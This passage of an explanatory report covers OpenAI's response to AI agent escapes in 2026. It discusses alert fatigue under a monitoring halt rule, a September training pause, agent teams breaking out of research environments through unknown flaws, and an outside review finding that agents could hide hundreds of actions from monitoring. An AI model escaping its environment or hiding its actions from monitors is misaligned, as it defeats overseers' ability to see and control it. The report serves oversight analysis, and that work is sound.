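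The rule depends on people taking alerts seriously. Suppose the monitors send ten urgent alerts a month, all false, and staff can rule out eight of them in time. Staff would still have to halt work twice a month over false alerts, and might become too quick to declare an alert false. Anthropic has had a similar problem. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. The rule also seems to predate full agreement on who may decide what, since OpenAI's technical report listed decision rights as unfinished work eight days later.

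### The September pause and its end

OpenAI responded much faster in September than it had to the signals of May and June. According to The Tribune, the pause began on 20 September, and training and internal use resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

The new monitoring and the 30-minute rule may explain the speed. If so, OpenAI had reduced the problem latency seen in the spring. Alternatively, everyone at the company may have been alert to escapes after an eventful summer. An escape in a quieter year would help show which explanation is right, because written rules should still work when people have stopped worrying.

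Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. This is the clearest sign that evidence influenced a restart, since OpenAI looked for reasons to stay paused. But it also set its own standard for restarting. According to The Tribune, OpenAI reported finding no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, which does not rule out harder ways.

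OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had restarted 22 days earlier. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.
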